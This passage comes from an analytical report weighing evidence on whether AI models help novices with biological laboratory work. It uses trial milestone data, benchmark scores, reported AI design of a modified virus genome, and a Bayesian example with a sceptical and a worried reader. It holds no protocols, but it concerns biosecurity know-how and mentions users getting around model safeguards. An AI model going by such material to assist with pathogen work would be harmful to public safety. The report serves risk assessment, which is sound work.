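AISI's own protocol-writing trial supports its conclusion for written work. For laboratory work, the best public evidence is participants' progress in the trial by Hong and colleagues, who set an intermediate milestone for each task. In cell culture, 75 per cent of the AI group reached the milestone, compared with 64 per cent of the control group. The figures were 29 and 24 per cent for DNA assembly, 18 and 9 per cent for measuring RNA, and 13 per cent in both groups for producing a harmless virus.

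None of these differences was statistically significant. The AI group did pass the simplest task, measuring small volumes of liquid, in a median of about two days instead of three, and this difference was significant. These results are consistent with a barrier that is eroding slowly, but also with one that AI lowers only for basic techniques.

The National Academies committee studied specialised design tools, so no cell in the table bears directly on its conclusion. The new evidence comes from a part of the 2026 edition about such tools. In it, Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, and they call this the first use of generative AI to design at the scale of a whole genome.

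Whether this contradicts the committee depends on whether a heavily modified virus counts as a new one. The virus also infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues cite other work in which models produced designs for pathogens more harmful than natural ones, but they note that AI-generated proteins often fail to function as intended, so the designs may not work.

The committee's broader conclusion, that AI helps mainly with ideas and design, needs no revision. The evidence on chatbots has a similar pattern.

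#### From safeguards to danger

The number of blocked or banned users is a poor measure of how much danger there was. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the five cases of scientists using Claude by saying that Anthropic "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". But much of the work went ahead, and Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

The same caution applies to decisions about new models. Suppose a company whose model passes its biology tests would add safeguards 95 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. For someone who has already taken the test results into account, the decision to add safeguards has a likelihood ratio of only 95/80, or about 1.2. It would raise a 20 per cent estimate of danger to 23 per cent.

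The decision would be stronger evidence if the company rarely added safeguards without good reason. If it did so for only 20 per cent of harmless models that passed the tests, the ratio would be 4.75 and the estimate would rise to 54 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Two readers and one trial

The claim that AI doubles the rate at which novices complete a laboratory workflow is a good test of the procedure, because the evidence is weak and people disagree about it. Suppose a sceptical reader, who believes text is a poor way to teach manual skills, starts by giving the claim a 20 per cent probability, and a worried reader starts at 70 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both think the only alternative is that AI makes no difference.

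The number of people who finished the trial by Hong and colleagues is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the rate. Dividing each reader's odds of a doubling by 2.6 lowers the sceptic's probability from 20 to 9 per cent and the worried reader's from 70 to 47 per cent.

Models have outscored experts on several benchmarks, but many of these tests share authors, methods and models, so the readers count them as one result. If success on the benchmarks bears on laboratory work, suppose high scores have a 90 per cent chance when AI doubles completion and a 30 per cent chance when it does not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If it has no bearing, high scores are equally likely either way and the ratio is 1.

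Suppose the readers think there is an even chance that the benchmarks are relevant. Using the rule for weak relevance, with a 50 per cent chance of high scores if the benchmarks are irrelevant, the ratio is

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75

The final odds are then

sceptic: 0.25 × (1/2.6) × 1.75 ≈ 0.17, or 14 per cent

worried reader: 2.33 × (1/2.6) × 1.75 ≈ 1.57, or 61 per cent

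They began 50 percentage points apart and are still 47 points apart. The next table varies the chance that the benchmarks are relevant.

| Chance that benchmarks are relevant | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 1.33 | 11 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1.75 | 14 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 3 | 22 per cent | 73 per cent |

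#### Which assumption matters most

A reader's starting view affects the answer more than the relevance of the benchmarks does. Moving from no relevance to full relevance raises the sceptic's answer by 13 points and the worried reader's by 26. Swapping one reader's starting view for the other's changes the answer by 38 to 51 points, depending on the row.

Whether the benchmarks are relevant can still change the answer to a particular question. The worried reader concludes that a doubling is more likely than not if there is even a 10 per cent chance that they are relevant. The sceptic stays below 50 per cent in every row, and would need benchmark evidence with a ratio of more than 10 to exceed it.

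The worried reader and the sceptic keep disagreeing because they interpret the evidence in the same way. Each piece multiplies both readers' odds by the same number, so the worried reader's odds stay about nine times the sceptic's. Their probabilities come close together only when the evidence is strong enough to push both towards 0 or 100 per cent.

A larger trial could do that. Suppose it had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a doubling and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A null result would lower the readers' probabilities from 14 and 61 per cent to about 1 and 8 per cent, while a significant result would raise them to about 76 and 97 per cent. If the control group succeeded at the same rate as in the first trial, the larger trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

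Counting the benchmarks separately would create false agreement. If both readers treated three fully relevant benchmarks as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 27. The sceptic would move from 9 to 72 per cent and the worried reader from 47 to 96 per cent.

The starting view can also cause double counting, though less obviously. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected AI to slightly more than double completion, from 12 to 27 per cent, so a worried reader might reasonably start from their forecasts. But o3's score on the virology test was public by then, and many forecasters had probably taken it into account. A reader who starts from their forecasts should therefore update on the trial but not on the older benchmarks.

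#### What happens if the question changes

The two readers would disagree much less about a larger effect. Suppose each gave a fivefold increase the same starting probability as they gave the smaller one. The trial counts against a fivefold increase by nearly 40 to 1, so they would end up at about 1 and 6 per cent before considering the benchmarks. Treating the benchmarks as fully relevant would raise these figures only to about 2 and 15 per cent.

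The trial provides almost no evidence for or against a smaller effect. The completion counts are only about 1.3 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it raises completion by 30 per cent. The pooled model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all five tasks gives a 78 per cent probability that AI raised completion of the core sequence, and its best estimate of the increase is about 30 per cent. A reader who accepts that model might reject both original hypotheses and conclude that AI gives a modest gain.

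The disagreement also may not affect the readers' decisions. Both would guard against a doubling if their threshold for safeguards were 5 per cent, but only the worried reader would if it were 50 per cent.

### Applying the results to late-2026 models

No published laboratory trial appears to cover any model released after August 2025. The newest models in Hong and colleagues' trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had Opus 4.1 for only the last five days. Any conclusion about laboratory work with the models of December 2026 is therefore an extrapolation.

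Newer models score higher on biology tests. On the molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, the best model in their study scored 49.2 per cent by itself. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 per cent when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. On the human pathogen test, the models in the trial averaged 41.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 per cent. If safeguards are equal, an assessor can reasonably expect the gains in computer-based work to persist.

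The transcript analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives the strongest reason to expect more help in the laboratory. They looked at how people chose which pieces to join in the DNA assembly task, a step done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as requesting the right ones. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right.

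Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 people had used the wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 per cent) did. A lack of manual skill may therefore have stopped fewer people than the overall success rate of 16 per cent suggests.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, twice as many as did.

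This estimate is probably too high. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have failed even with good advice.

Even a real improvement of this size could be hard to detect. If it doubled the number of people who finished the whole workflow, from four to eight, the difference from the control group's five would still not be statistically significant.

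The trial's age also changes the two readers' estimates. Suppose both think there is a 30 per cent chance that newer models can double completion if the mid-2025 models could not, and that no model has lost the ability. The sceptic's estimate then rises from 14 to 40 per cent, and the worried reader's from 61 to 73 per cent. The gap between them narrows from 47 points to 33, but only because the old trial constrains the sceptic less.

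Anthropic has added broader biological safeguards to its public models since most of these trials. An ordinary user in late 2026 may therefore get less help on some subjects than the trials suggest, while someone who gets around the safeguards may get more. An assessor should state which of these users a conclusion applies to.

### Conclusions that stay the same

The revised conclusions barely reduce uncertainty about overall risk. None of the table's rows covers how many people want to attempt an attack, whether they can get materials, or whether they could release what they made. A trial of AI cannot answer these questions, however large it is.

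By a rough calculation, better uplift evidence alone would only slightly reduce uncertainty about outbreak risk. Before they learned the laboratory trial's results, the middle half of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave outbreak risks that covered a 200-fold range. Suppose one person is that uncertain, and that the risk changes in proportion to laboratory completion. The trial's interval for AI's effect, from 0.24 to 2.62, covers an 11-fold range. If the uncertainties are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, learning AI's effect exactly would narrow the 200-fold range only to about 190-fold.

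Assuming that risk rises in proportion to uplift gives a larger increase than the forecasters expected, since they associated even a fivefold uplift with only about a twofold rise in risk. They may have expected other obstacles to remain, or doubted that the trial resembles what an attacker would do.

Bengio and colleagues warned that pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world usefulness. That warning also holds, because novices in the later trials often got less out of the models than benchmark scores would suggest.

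The evidence also doesn't settle how much protection inexperience provides. Jia and colleagues consider inexperience a weak barrier to the simplest harmful projects, while the laboratory trial measured success at a longer workflow, so neither can refute the other.

It is also still unclear whether novices or trained people gain more. Both groups gained a good deal in computer-based trials, but the tasks and scoring differed too much to compare the gains, and the laboratory evidence covers only novices.
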